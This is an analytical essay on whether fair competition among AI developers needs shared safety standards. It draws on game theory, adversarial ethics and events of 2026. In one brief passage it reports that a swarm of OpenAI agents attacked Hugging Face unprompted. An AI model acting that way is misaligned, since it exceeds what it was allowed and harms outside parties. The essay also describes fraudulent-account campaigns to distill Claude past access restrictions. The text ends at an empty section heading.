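# Does Fair Competition in AI Development Need a Minimum of Cooperation?

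## The question, the competitors and the events of 2026

Companies and states compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some researchers, and since 2026 the heads of several leading companies, argue that this competition can go well only if the rivals first cooperate on a few things, such as common safety standards and a way to check that everyone follows them. Baseline cooperation means the least that rivals must agree on and keep to while competing in everything else. Fair competition means, roughly, rivalry under rules that bind all competitors equally and reward better products rather than harm to others.

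OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a short version of the argument on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a post on OpenAI's website, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, but that they also want common standards. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. The company pointed to the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for standards that would let developers be careful without falling behind, A News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A company that has slowed down for safety has an obvious interest in seeing its rivals do the same. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is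 a reason to test it on evidence from outside the companies.

### Who competes, and on what

Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google with its laboratory Google DeepMind, Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He was explaining why a six-week delay at Anthropic was a large concession, so he had some reason to make the gaps sound small.

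Smaller developers, such as the Canadian company Cohere, sell models but spend much less than the leading companies. They have their own stake in any common rule (a limit or duty that binds every competitor at once), because the largest companies would probably have the most say in writing it. Open-weight developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their models' trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the models. They cannot recall a model once other people have copied it, so a safety rule that applies only after release would have little effect.

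States compete mostly through the companies within their borders. They can regulate those companies lightly or heavily and restrict what foreign rivals may buy. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), President Donald Trump sees leadership in AI as a contest between the United States and China and therefore wants as little regulation as possible.

The companies compete on capability (what their models can do), speed of release, price, talent and computing power. A slightly weaker model at a much lower price can still win business. Computing power means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Developers need more of it to train more capable models and to serve more customers, and it is expensive. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, which WPXI described as the largest initial public offering on record.

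The more a company gains by being first, the more speed matters. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explained that the first company to build something may patent it or keep it secret, make it hard for customers to switch away, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its competitors. But latecomers often do better, they wrote, because they can learn from the leader's research and wait until the market and the regulations are clearer. They did not claim to know which effect is stronger in AI. Their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and they described it as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also noted that the race may have no finish line, so that companies compete to stay ahead indefinitely.

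Competition for talent can make AI companies more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterwards, and he calls this a "race to the top". This is one chief executive's account of his own company's good influence, so it deserves some skepticism, but the mechanism is plausible because researchers are scarce and some of them care how their employer behaves. Amodei also grants that a commercial race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their safety spending in response to one another, is "very real".

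### Helmets and cartels

How could companies that would all like to be more careful end up less careful than any of them wants? The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), illustrated this kind of trap with ice hockey. In 1969 a stick blow to the head badly injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, and *Newsweek* reported why players still would not choose to wear helmets. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity, but many players believed that a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule from opponents. EconPort's *Why do hockey players support helmet rules*, a university teaching page, points out that everyone knew of the danger, so ignorance had little to do with it.

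Yet when players voted in secret, they almost always favoured a rule that required helmets, Taipei Times (2005) reported in the month that Schelling won the Nobel Prize in economics. Players could want the rule and still play bareheaded, because a player who wears a helmet alone gives up a little of his edge against opponents who don't. If everyone wears one, nobody is at a disadvantage and everyone is safer. This is a collective action problem, a situation in which all would be better off cooperating, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. The helmet rule solves it, and the players still compete as hard as before.

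Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, argued that responsible AI development can have the same structure. Testing carefully, delaying a release and abandoning a project all take time and money. If being first brings an advantage, a company that does these things alone may fall behind one that doesn't. This argument holds only if the companies actually prefer a world in which all of them are careful, as the players preferred a league with helmets. Askell and her colleagues believed that many AI companies do. A company that does not care about the risk faces no collective action problem, and it would need a regulator rather than an agreement.

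Hockey is also an easier case than AI. A league can require helmets, and a referee can easily see who isn't wearing one. A helmet mainly protects the player who wears it, whereas an AI system's failure can hurt people who never bought or used it, so self-interest gives a company less reason to prevent the harm.

Companies also face a legal difficulty that hockey players do not. Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, exists to keep companies competing so that buyers get lower prices and better products. Agreements between rivals are suspect because companies that jointly hold back output, quality or innovation escape competitive pressure and leave their customers worse off. The US law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could view an agreement among AI developers to slow down in the same way. Companies may therefore need a government's help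 to use the players' remedy, a vote among the competitors themselves.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that fair competition in AI needs cooperation may mean any of three things:

- Competition by its nature rests on shared rules.
- Without a shared floor, meaning a minimum standard that binds every rival, competitors cut safety.
- Without a shared floor, the gains from AI stay with a few.

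One claim about the nature of competition is that it rests on shared rules. Two shops, for example, can hardly compete for customers unless both can rely on property rights and contracts. Someone could accept this claim and still deny that AI companies need to agree on anything new, because ordinary law may already supply the rules.

The claim about safety is a prediction of how companies behave, and evidence can count against it. If customers, courts and prospective employees punish careless developers heavily enough, safety should hold up without any agreement. The claim about gains concerns who ends up with the profits, the influence and access to the technology, and it can be false even if the safety claim is true. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, objected in September 2026 that the plan then under discussion would have "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" agree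 on the standards and speed limits for everyone (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). If he is right, the same agreement could make AI safer and leave control over it in fewer hands.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Agents are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

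*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter, appeared the same month. By late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Pacing means deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly, though not necessarily stopping, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is Schelling's problem. The letter is good evidence of how this pressure feels to people inside the companies, but it doesn't measure how much safety work has been forgone as a result.

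They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, arguing that nobody has such tools yet. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, and their request was narrower than some of the comments beneath it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

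The company heads went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, and set out three steps, from independent evaluators inside each company to coordination between governments. He thought calls for a slowdown as far back as 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the work of building the next AI, and because the July attack had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents might do with greater capabilities. He granted that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

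*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their endorsements differed. *We must slow the pace* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on independent evaluators, while Musk wrote that Amodei was "right" and reposted one of his own old warnings. Huamani and Chan observed that any of the laboratories could in theory slow down at any time without asking the others, but that competition had driven much of the progress and both Anthropic and OpenAI were then moving toward stock market listings. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that the coordination needed for a real slowdown was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

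Trump rejected the idea almost at once. He told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026), written for the US broadcaster NPR, reports that he also spoke of "negative forces" predicting things that would not happen. *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Part of this is disagreement about how large the danger is, but the remark about winning moves the helmet problem up from companies to countries. From Washington, a rule that binds every American company looks like unilateral restraint, because the United States would slow down while its rivals remained free not to.

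On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress and on the improvements in monitoring that should come before each new threshold. OpenAI published its post on common standards on 30 November. That day Amodei also followed up his September essay with an outline for legislation, and announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

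So one frontier developer did slow down alone, at least briefly. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% that day, WPXI reported. The delay evidently did not scare investors, although one day's trading is weak evidence and the essay gave them much else to react to. The delay also came during a period of faster progress. A few weeks earlier METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had reviewed Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

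The government and the companies also continued to deal with each other after Trump's refusal. His administration had meanwhile secured a voluntary accord on safety controls, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December, officials met representatives of the signatories to set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The first deadline was 31 December 2026.

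## What makes competition fair, and whether it always rests on cooperation

OpenAI's case for common standards is partly a complaint about fairness: a developer that stops to check its models falls behind one that carries on. Whether that is unfair depends on what people mean by the word, and they mean at least four things:

- Equal rules: the same rules bind every competitor.
- Clean means: nobody wins by fraud, by force or by harming outsiders.
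- Open entry: newcomers have a real chance.
- Acceptable shares: the winners don't end up with far too much, or everyone else with far too little.

In *Rival views of economic competition*, the sociologists Ergen and Kohl (2020) list the intuitions that people typically bring to disputes about fair competition: rivals of very unequal size make a poor contest, everyone should start from equal conditions, nobody should set out to destroy a competitor, and nobody should commit fraud. They separate these from a deeper debate about whether a society should want competition in a given area at all, and the question of who ends up with what belongs mostly to that debate. Some people who call the AI race unfair object to having a race at all, rather than to how it is run.

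A competition can be fair in one sense and unfair in another. In Hungary in 1994, soon after the state had privatised food production, paprika makers ground old paint into the spice to improve its colour. Much of the paint contained lead, and doctors traced an epidemic of lead poisoning to it. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), uses this case to show how one firm's dishonest tactic pushes the others to copy it. The competition was fair in that all the makers faced the same rules and the same lax enforcement, but unfair in that they used dishonest means to compete.

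Competitors can also use clean means under unequal rules. If a government exempts one airline from a tax, that airline can undercut the others without lying to anyone. A new jet engine maker faces the same laws as the established makers, and nobody cheats it, but entry is hardly open because it would need a great deal of money and many years before its first sale. In recorded music, anyone can upload a song, yet a few performers earn most of the money. A town's water company may have no rivals and still share the benefits acceptably if it charges everyone a low price.

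### Does competition presuppose cooperation?

The legal philosopher Jules Coleman, in his book *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), defended the claim that competition by its nature rests on shared rules. Steven Walt reconstructed and then attacked Coleman's argument in *The Relation Between Competition and Cooperation* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*). Both use "competition" and "cooperation" in a technical sense. People compete when each picks their own best strategy, given what the others are doing. They cooperate when they give up these individual strategies for a joint one, which usually requires them to agree on a plan, divide the gains and make sure that everyone complies.

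Coleman's argument then runs in four steps:

1. A perfectly competitive market, the economists' ideal in which no buyer or seller is big enough to affect prices, needs secure property and an absence of force and fraud.
2. Secure property and the absence of force and fraud take the form of prohibitions.
3. Prohibitions are a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it, and people provide them by cooperating.
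4. So even perfect competition presupposes some cooperation.

Walt objects that a perfectly competitive market needs there to be no theft, but doesn't need anyone to forbid it. The traders might have no wish to steal, each might have independently adopted a personal norm against it, or stealing might be technically impossible. Walt grants that these are "bare logical possibilities" and that actual markets need enforced bans on force and fraud. His objection therefore applies only to ideal markets, whereas AI companies compete in an actual one.

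It is more doubtful that prohibitions require cooperation, at least in a sense that implies AI companies should agree on something. A king can make a market possible by punishing thieves, without the merchants' agreement. Walt quotes Marx on how much of history consists of conquest, robbery and murder, and argues that institutions can also grow out of choices that nobody coordinated. Coleman could answer that people who accept a market at all are cooperating by choosing it. But then every choice of institution counts as cooperation, and the claim that competition needs cooperation becomes too weak to show what AI companies should do.

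Coleman also argues that competition results from a failure to cooperate. Two bakers whose loaves cost $2 to make would fix the price at $4 if they could, but each can win the other's customers by charging $3.90, then $3.80, and so on until the price is close to $2. Walt replies that bakers who never tried to fix a price compete just as hard, so competition needs only the absence of price-fixing, not a failed attempt at it.

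That seems right, so cooperation over the rules can support competition, while cooperation over prices destroys it. Writing for Econlib, the economist Timothy Taylor describes competing under agreed rules as deeply cooperative, but warns that insiders often cooperate at the expense of outsiders, as companies do when they jointly lobby for favours that consumers and taxpayers pay for. The fact that an arrangement is cooperative is therefore not enough to recommend it.

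### What rivals may do to each other

Heath's work belongs to adversarial ethics, the study of how people should behave in contests, where they may do things to each other that would be wrong elsewhere. A footballer about to score shouldn't stop to ask how he would like it if his opponents did the same to him, and neither should a petrol station owner about to cut prices.

Heath uses runners to explain why a society would permit such behaviour. The most gifted runner wins whether nobody trains or everyone trains equally hard, but if everyone trains, they all give up their time. For the runners, then, training is a race to the bottom. Society approves of it anyway because spectators get to see people run faster than anyone has before. Similarly, price-cutting reduces sellers' profits, but buyers gain, and everyone can tell from the resulting prices how scarce things are. Heath calls a competition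 healthy when the benefits to outsiders outweigh what the competitors lose. Steroids create the same pressure as training, since one user forces the rest to follow, but they damage the athletes' health.

The purpose of the contest therefore limits what rivals may do. In 1994 the ex-husband of the figure skater Tonya Harding hired a man to break the leg of her rival Nancy Kerrigan. The attack might have helped Harding win, but it did nothing to produce better skating. Heath thinks healthy contests differ from unhealthy ones more in their rules than in the competitors' motives, because competitors will always want to win.

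He derives five duties for companies. They should not profit from market failures, for example by pushing costs onto outsiders, exploiting what customers cannot know, or using market power. They should not cheat, exploit loopholes, or lobby against rules that would correct a market failure. They also should not copy a rival's misconduct, which can excuse a company for doing the same but never justify it.

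Heath admits that competitive pressure would probably keep any corporation from living up to all of this in the near term. This is a better argument for common rules than anything in Coleman. If competition keeps a decent company from meeting these standards alone, a rule that holds its rivals to the same standards makes it possible for the company to meet them.

Heath's standard, however, is efficiency. He covers clean means thoroughly and touches on open entry when he discusses market power, but a perfectly efficient market can still leave most of the gains with a few people. Martin (2012), in *Rivalité et marchés*, a doctoral thesis that Heath examined, proposes a wider test, under which the harms done by a system of rivalry must be acceptable given what it achieves, and the balance must be better than under the alternatives. This test could at least take into account what happens to the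 losers.

Games show how far competition can turn into cooperation. In *Competition as Cooperation*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2016) observes that he often has to try hard to beat his opponents if they are to enjoy themselves. He builds on Bernard Suits, who held that to play a game is to take on unnecessary obstacles for the sake of the activity they make possible. A marathon runner could reach the finishing line by taxi, but that would defeat the point. Opponents provide some of the obstacles, so if both players are there for the struggle, each helps the other by getting in her way. Both still try to win, but winning is what Nguyen calls a disposable end, which they care about during the game and drop afterwards. Players who want the victory itself remain antagonists, because only one side can have it.

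AI companies really want to win, and they keep the revenue and influence they gain, so their competition can't become cooperation in Nguyen's full sense. Another part of his argument applies better to AI. Steven Weimer holds that the players' consent is what makes hostile acts in sport acceptable. Nguyen responds with the example of an expert fighter who picks out cocky beginners, gets them to agree to a match and humiliates them. The beginners consented and the expert broke no rule, but he still did something nasty. A good contest also needs well-designed rules and reasonably matched opponents, which is why sports have rankings and divisions. By analogy, a small AI developer's agreement to compete under the same rules as the giants doesn't show that the contest is good.

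The stakes matter too. The philosopher G. A. Cohen called every market "a system of predation". Althorpe (2025), in *Community through market competition*, answers that market rivals can be on friendly terms, but only if regulation turns a high-stakes contest into a low-stakes one that people still take seriously. The AI race is far from meeting that condition.

### Why the existing rules may not be enough

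The objection that ordinary law already supplies the shared rules has some merit. Property law protects AI companies' data centres, contract law protects their deals with customers, and criminal law bans them from defrauding investors or sabotaging one another.

Hockey shows why this doesn't settle the matter. The sport had rules and referees in 1969, but the players still wanted a rule requiring helmets. One of them told *Newsweek* that it was "foolish not to wear a helmet", but that he didn't wear one because the other players didn't. After Teddy Green's injury, another player, Don Awrey, said he would start wearing a helmet and didn't care what anybody said, but Schelling noted in 1973 that Awrey did not wear one.

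Schelling also showed that people can gain from restraint even if some others refuse it. He used *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members would gain by restraining themselves together even if nobody else did.

Suppose, for example, that five companies compete, that careful testing costs a company 3 points in lost business, and that each company that tests adds 1 point to all five, including itself, because the public trusts the industry more. If nobody tests, everyone scores 0. A company that tests alone scores 1 − 3 = −2, so it won't. If all five test, each scores 5 − 3 = 2. If three test, each of them scores 3 − 3 = 0, no better than if nobody tested. If four test, each of them scores 4 − 3 = 1, so *k* is 4, and the fifth scores 4 without testing. Four companies would therefore gain by an agreement among themselves, though they would resent the fifth.

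In other cases the number of outsiders matters more than the size of the group. Schelling mentions whaling. If enough ships hunt without limit, the whalers who hold back will be no better off for it, however many they are.

But a rule is not good just because the competitors want it. The bakers would also vote in secret for a ban on price cuts, because competition pushes them into cutting prices just as it pushes the hockey players into playing without helmets. Heath cites the film *Chariots of Fire*, in which British college runners have an unspoken norm against training too hard and put pressure on the outsider who ignores it. Their norm spares them effort but leaves spectators worse off, whereas a helmet rule barely affects spectators. Anyone who proposes a new rule for AI companies therefore has to show that a company would be at a serious disadvantage if it followed the rule alone, and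 that people outside the industry would be no worse off if all the companies followed it.

### Skipped tests and bigger data centres

Suppose a company releases a model a month before its rivals by skipping the tests for dangerous abilities. If no law requires the tests, the company has kept to equal rules. Whether its means were clean depends on who bears the risk. Heath asks whether a company has lowered its costs or only moved them onto people who get nothing in return. Skipping a test that never finds anything is a real saving, but skipping one that would have shown that the model helps criminals break into hospital computers moves the cost to the hospitals. Heath thinks a company's own managers are usually best placed to know which they are doing. This is a problem because they also have a financial interest in the answer.

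The conclusion is different for the other kinds of fairness. Tests cost money, so a race without them may be easier for a small developer to enter. The effect on shares depends on whether a month's lead becomes a lasting one.

General law covers part of this case. A company that lies to its customers about its tests risks a fraud claim, and people injured by its model can try to sue. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, the victims may struggle to prove which system caused it, and a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. A common testing rule would apply before release. How often competition actually pushes companies to skip tests is a factual question that cannot be settled by considering fairness alone.

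Suppose a company runs every test and wins because it has ten times the computing power of anyone else. If it bought its chips honestly, it hasn't cheated anyone or broken any rules. Like extra training in sport, extra computing power is hard on rivals, but it gives users better models. A company that bought up chips mainly to keep them from its competitors would be doing something closer to the attack on Kerrigan.

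Even when all the buying is honest, new companies can struggle to enter the market. A newcomer with good ideas but few chips is like Nguyen's beginner in the ring with an expert, and Ergen and Kohl's intuition about unequal size applies. The gains may also go to very few people, even if no one has done anything wrong. A safety agreement would not help with either problem, and an expensive testing rule might make entry even harder. Remedies would have to address access to computing power or the distribution of profits. The rules are also unequal across borders, since US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips.

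### Distilling a rival's model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Frontier developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor distills their models. Liu (2026) reported for CNN, in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, that most leading providers of closed models explicitly ban the practice.

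On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating Anthropic's terms of service and its regional restrictions, under which Claude is not available in China.

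Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies allegedly used resellers that spread the traffic over large pools of accounts. One network allegedly ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction with ordinary customers' requests. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, other account data and patterns of use, and that unnamed industry partners had seen similar activity. This evidence is fairly specific, but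 it comes from the injured party, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

Liu reported that OpenAI had made similar charges earlier that month, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the capabilities of US developers. According to Just Security's summary, OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

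By then the US government was also accusing Chinese companies of distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes a National Security Agency advisory of 8 September against six of them, and adds that Anthropic has separately attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. The article also notes that these disclosures don't measure how much of China's progress in AI depends on distillation. Even if copying was widespread, it may explain only a little of that progress.

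The Chinese replies mostly concern motives. In June Anthropic also accused the technology company Alibaba. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run *Global Times* that the charges were an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). A month later Liu Bin of China's foreign ministry said it was wrong and unproductive for some countries to overemphasize distillation, according to vc.ru's *Китай «отмахнулся» от обвинений в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian article that cites Bloomberg. Neither reply answers the charge about false accounts.

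A stronger objection is that the accusers also trained on other people's work. US developers built their models from enormous amounts of writing, pictures and code, much of it used without its creators' permission, and authors and publishers have sued several of them. If this was fair because the result is new and useful, a company that distils Claude can make the same argument, and if learning from someone's work requires permission, the developers needed it too. The developers can point to one real difference, which is that a writer whose book ended up in the training data had usually made no contract with them, whereas a user of Claude accepts terms before using it. That difference supports a charge of breaking a promise, but gives much less support to the idea that the developers own whatever another model can learn from theirs.

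The four kinds of fairness lead to more conflicting judgments here than in the other cases. Using false accounts is fraud, so it fails the test of clean means whether or not distillation itself is fair. Distilling through an honest, paid account breaks the terms of use, but it harms outsiders only if the resulting model is more dangerous. Anthropic says that it may be, because the copy can lack the original's safeguards against uses such as cybercrime and biological weapons. The danger may well be real, but Anthropic had another reason to stress it, because it used the same announcement to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported.

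Distillation has some merit by the standards of open entry and acceptable shares. It gives latecomers a cheap way to catch up, and customers get more models to choose from at lower prices. A ban in the terms of use makes entry harder, because anyone who wants to work with the best tool has to promise not to use it to build a rival. Carmakers, by contrast, buy each other's cars and take them apart to see how they work. The developers' best argument is that distillation reproduces the results of research at what Anthropic calls "a fraction of the cost", and that fewer companies will pay for research that others can copy so cheaply. How much protection they need is an ordinary question of economic policy, like the one patent law settles with a time limit. But terms of use are not a common rule like patent law, since each developer writes its own and its competitors have no say in them.

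At least one Chinese company seems to have taken Heath's high road. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. The ban may have been only a small disadvantage at first, when distillation was of limited use. The disadvantage would have grown as other companies caught up by distilling, and a rule that bound all of them would have removed it.

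## Why competition may push safety down

Askell and colleagues think that AI companies can end up in the hockey players' position over safety work. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Being first pays. A company that builds a new kind of system before its rivals earns more than the company that comes second.
2. Safety work costs speed. The weeks and money that go into testing a model cannot go into building the next one.
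3. Buyers, courts and regulators do not make developers bear the full harm that an unsafe system causes.
4. Rivals answer cuts with cuts. If one company skips safety work to move faster, the others have to do the same or fall behind.

If all this is true, every company may prefer a shared minimum standard of safety, but none will keep to it unless the others do. Each company ends up in about the same place in the race as if everyone had been careful, but with a more dangerous product. In the worst case, the companies cut safety until even the winner barely gains from racing.

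Competition may push safety down even if companies aren't unusually greedy. Askell and her colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. The researchers don't believe this is true, but other motives usually favour safety, so leaving those motives out shows how bad things could get. They also warn that describing companies this way may encourage companies to act accordingly.

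### Objections to the premises

Being first may bring little advantage, because latecomers can learn from the leader and even distill its model. The advantage would be much larger, though, if AI progress came in sudden leaps. Askell and her colleagues imagine a company whose tools for cyberattack and defence are more than ten years ahead of everyone else's. Such a company could undermine its competitors before customers or courts had time to react. They treat this as a hypothesis, and the argument does not depend on it.

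Safety work takes time and staff, and it can make a product worse or stop a company from selling it. For example, a developer of self-driving cars might have to limit the cars' speed, and a company might refuse to build a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties. But some safety work also helps the company commercially. A model that reliably does what its users ask is easier to sell, and a company that keeps its agents under control doesn't have to interrupt other work to fix problems they cause. The argument that competition reduces safety depends only on the remaining work, which hurts a company more by delaying a release than it helps by improving the product. Every developer eventually reaches a point where further testing falls into this category.

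Most companies have good reasons to make safe products even without an agreement. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper for general readers, points out that people wouldn't pay much for a car without working brakes. Companies that sell dangerous products also get sued and attract regulation. Askell and her colleagues accept this, but they think the pressure is weaker in AI:

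- Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is. Even its developers struggle to explain its decisions.
- Many of the victims are not buyers. If a court buys biased software for assessing defendants, the defendants suffer more than the court does.
- Some harms are hard to trace to one company. If people stop trusting what they read online, for instance, whom should they sue?
- Regulators need to understand a technology that changes quickly, and a company that dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another.

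Developers can compete on safety to some extent, because business customers don't want an agent that deletes their files or leaks their data. But those customers have much less reason to pay extra for safety that mainly protects other people, such as making a model less useful to someone planning a biological attack.

Liability and regulation are more promising. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and buyers already make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. This is an important limit on their argument, because if governments did the same for AI, safety could hold up without any agreement between the companies. The law would set the minimum, and the companies would cooperate only in the weak sense that merchants in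 a king's market do.

A company that falls behind can hire more people, buy more chips or settle for staying close behind the leader instead of cutting safety. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that generative AI might not have boomed so quickly without the rivalry between those two companies, but a company can speed up without becoming less careful if it also expands its testing. Direct evidence that competition pushes safety down would be something like records showing that companies test their models for fewer weeks when a rival is about to release one.

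Companies sometimes copy each other's precautions too. Anthropic published a framework for managing catastrophic risks in 2023, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, credits it with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. California and New York later put the idea into state law. So rivals can raise each other's safety standards as well as lower them, though writing a framework costs a company much less than delaying a product.

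### When cooperation pays

Whether a company should be careful depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Askell and her colleagues describe a game between two companies. Each can cooperate, by keeping its safety work at an acceptable level, or defect, by letting it drop. A company can get one of four payoffs:

- *a* if both companies cooperate
- *b* if it cooperates alone
- *c* if it defects alone
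- *d* if both defect

If *p* is the chance that the rival cooperates, a company does better by cooperating when

*p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d*

The left side is the average payoff from cooperating, and the right side is the average payoff from defecting.

Suppose that *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 2. On average, the company gets 4*p* if it cooperates and 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, if it defects. Cooperating is better only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. The company therefore does better by defecting even if it is certain that its rival will be careful, so trust alone won't lead it to cooperate. The rival reasons in the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

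If the payoff from defecting alone, *c*, falls to 3, defecting earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, and cooperating is better when *p* exceeds 2/3. If the payoff from cooperating alone, *b*, also rises to 1, cooperating earns 3*p* + 1 and is better when *p* exceeds 1/2. A single change can affect both payoffs. For example, if large customers start to prefer the more careful company, the careless company gains less by defecting alone, and its careful rival also loses less.

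Askell and her colleagues name five factors that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a letter in the inequality. Some of the examples come from OpenAI's summary:

- **High trust** means a higher *p*. Companies can build trust by showing how much they spend on safety or by developing tests together.
- **Shared upside** means a higher *a*. Companies gain more from being careful together if this prevents accidents that would have hurt all of them.
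- **Low exposure** means a higher *b*. Electronics makers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a maker that complied had little to lose if another didn't.
- **Low advantage** means a lower *c*. A company that ignores the standard for USB connectors gains little, because its plugs won't fit most devices.
- **Shared downside** means a lower *d*. After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear companies created a body to inspect one another's plants.

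The inequality shows that a higher *b* helps cooperation and a higher *c* hurts it, although a footnote in the paper reverses the two. A change in one payoff can also substitute for a change in another. With *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, *p* must exceed 2/3 for a company to cooperate. Raising *a* or *b* by one point, or lowering *c* or *d* by one point, reduces that threshold to 1/2.

However, a large enough shared downside can make a company less willing to cooperate the more it trusts its rival, as Askell and her colleagues acknowledge. If mutual carelessness is so dangerous that *d* falls to −1, and the other original numbers stay the same, a company does better by cooperating only if *p* is less than 1/2. If it expects its rival to be careful, it can safely cut corners, and if it expects its rival to be reckless, it does better to be careful. Convincing every company that a disaster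 would ruin them all may therefore produce one careful company and one free-rider.

The game is simpler than real life in other ways. Real companies can choose how much safety work to do, rather than all or none, and may do too little without realising it. They also can't always tell whether a rival is keeping its word. But they interact repeatedly, so they can build trust early and retaliate against a rival that breaks its word. Askell and her colleagues therefore think a one-round game makes the problem look harder than it is. They add that very rapid progress would leave less opportunity for this, because the race might be over before anyone could retaliate.

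Trust between the leading companies seems limited. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies dropped a plan to test each other's models after it had reached the contract stage. Mutual testing would have given each company better evidence about *p*. One failed deal is not enough to support Ehsan's explanation, a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape, because contracts fall through for many reasons.

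### A model of the race

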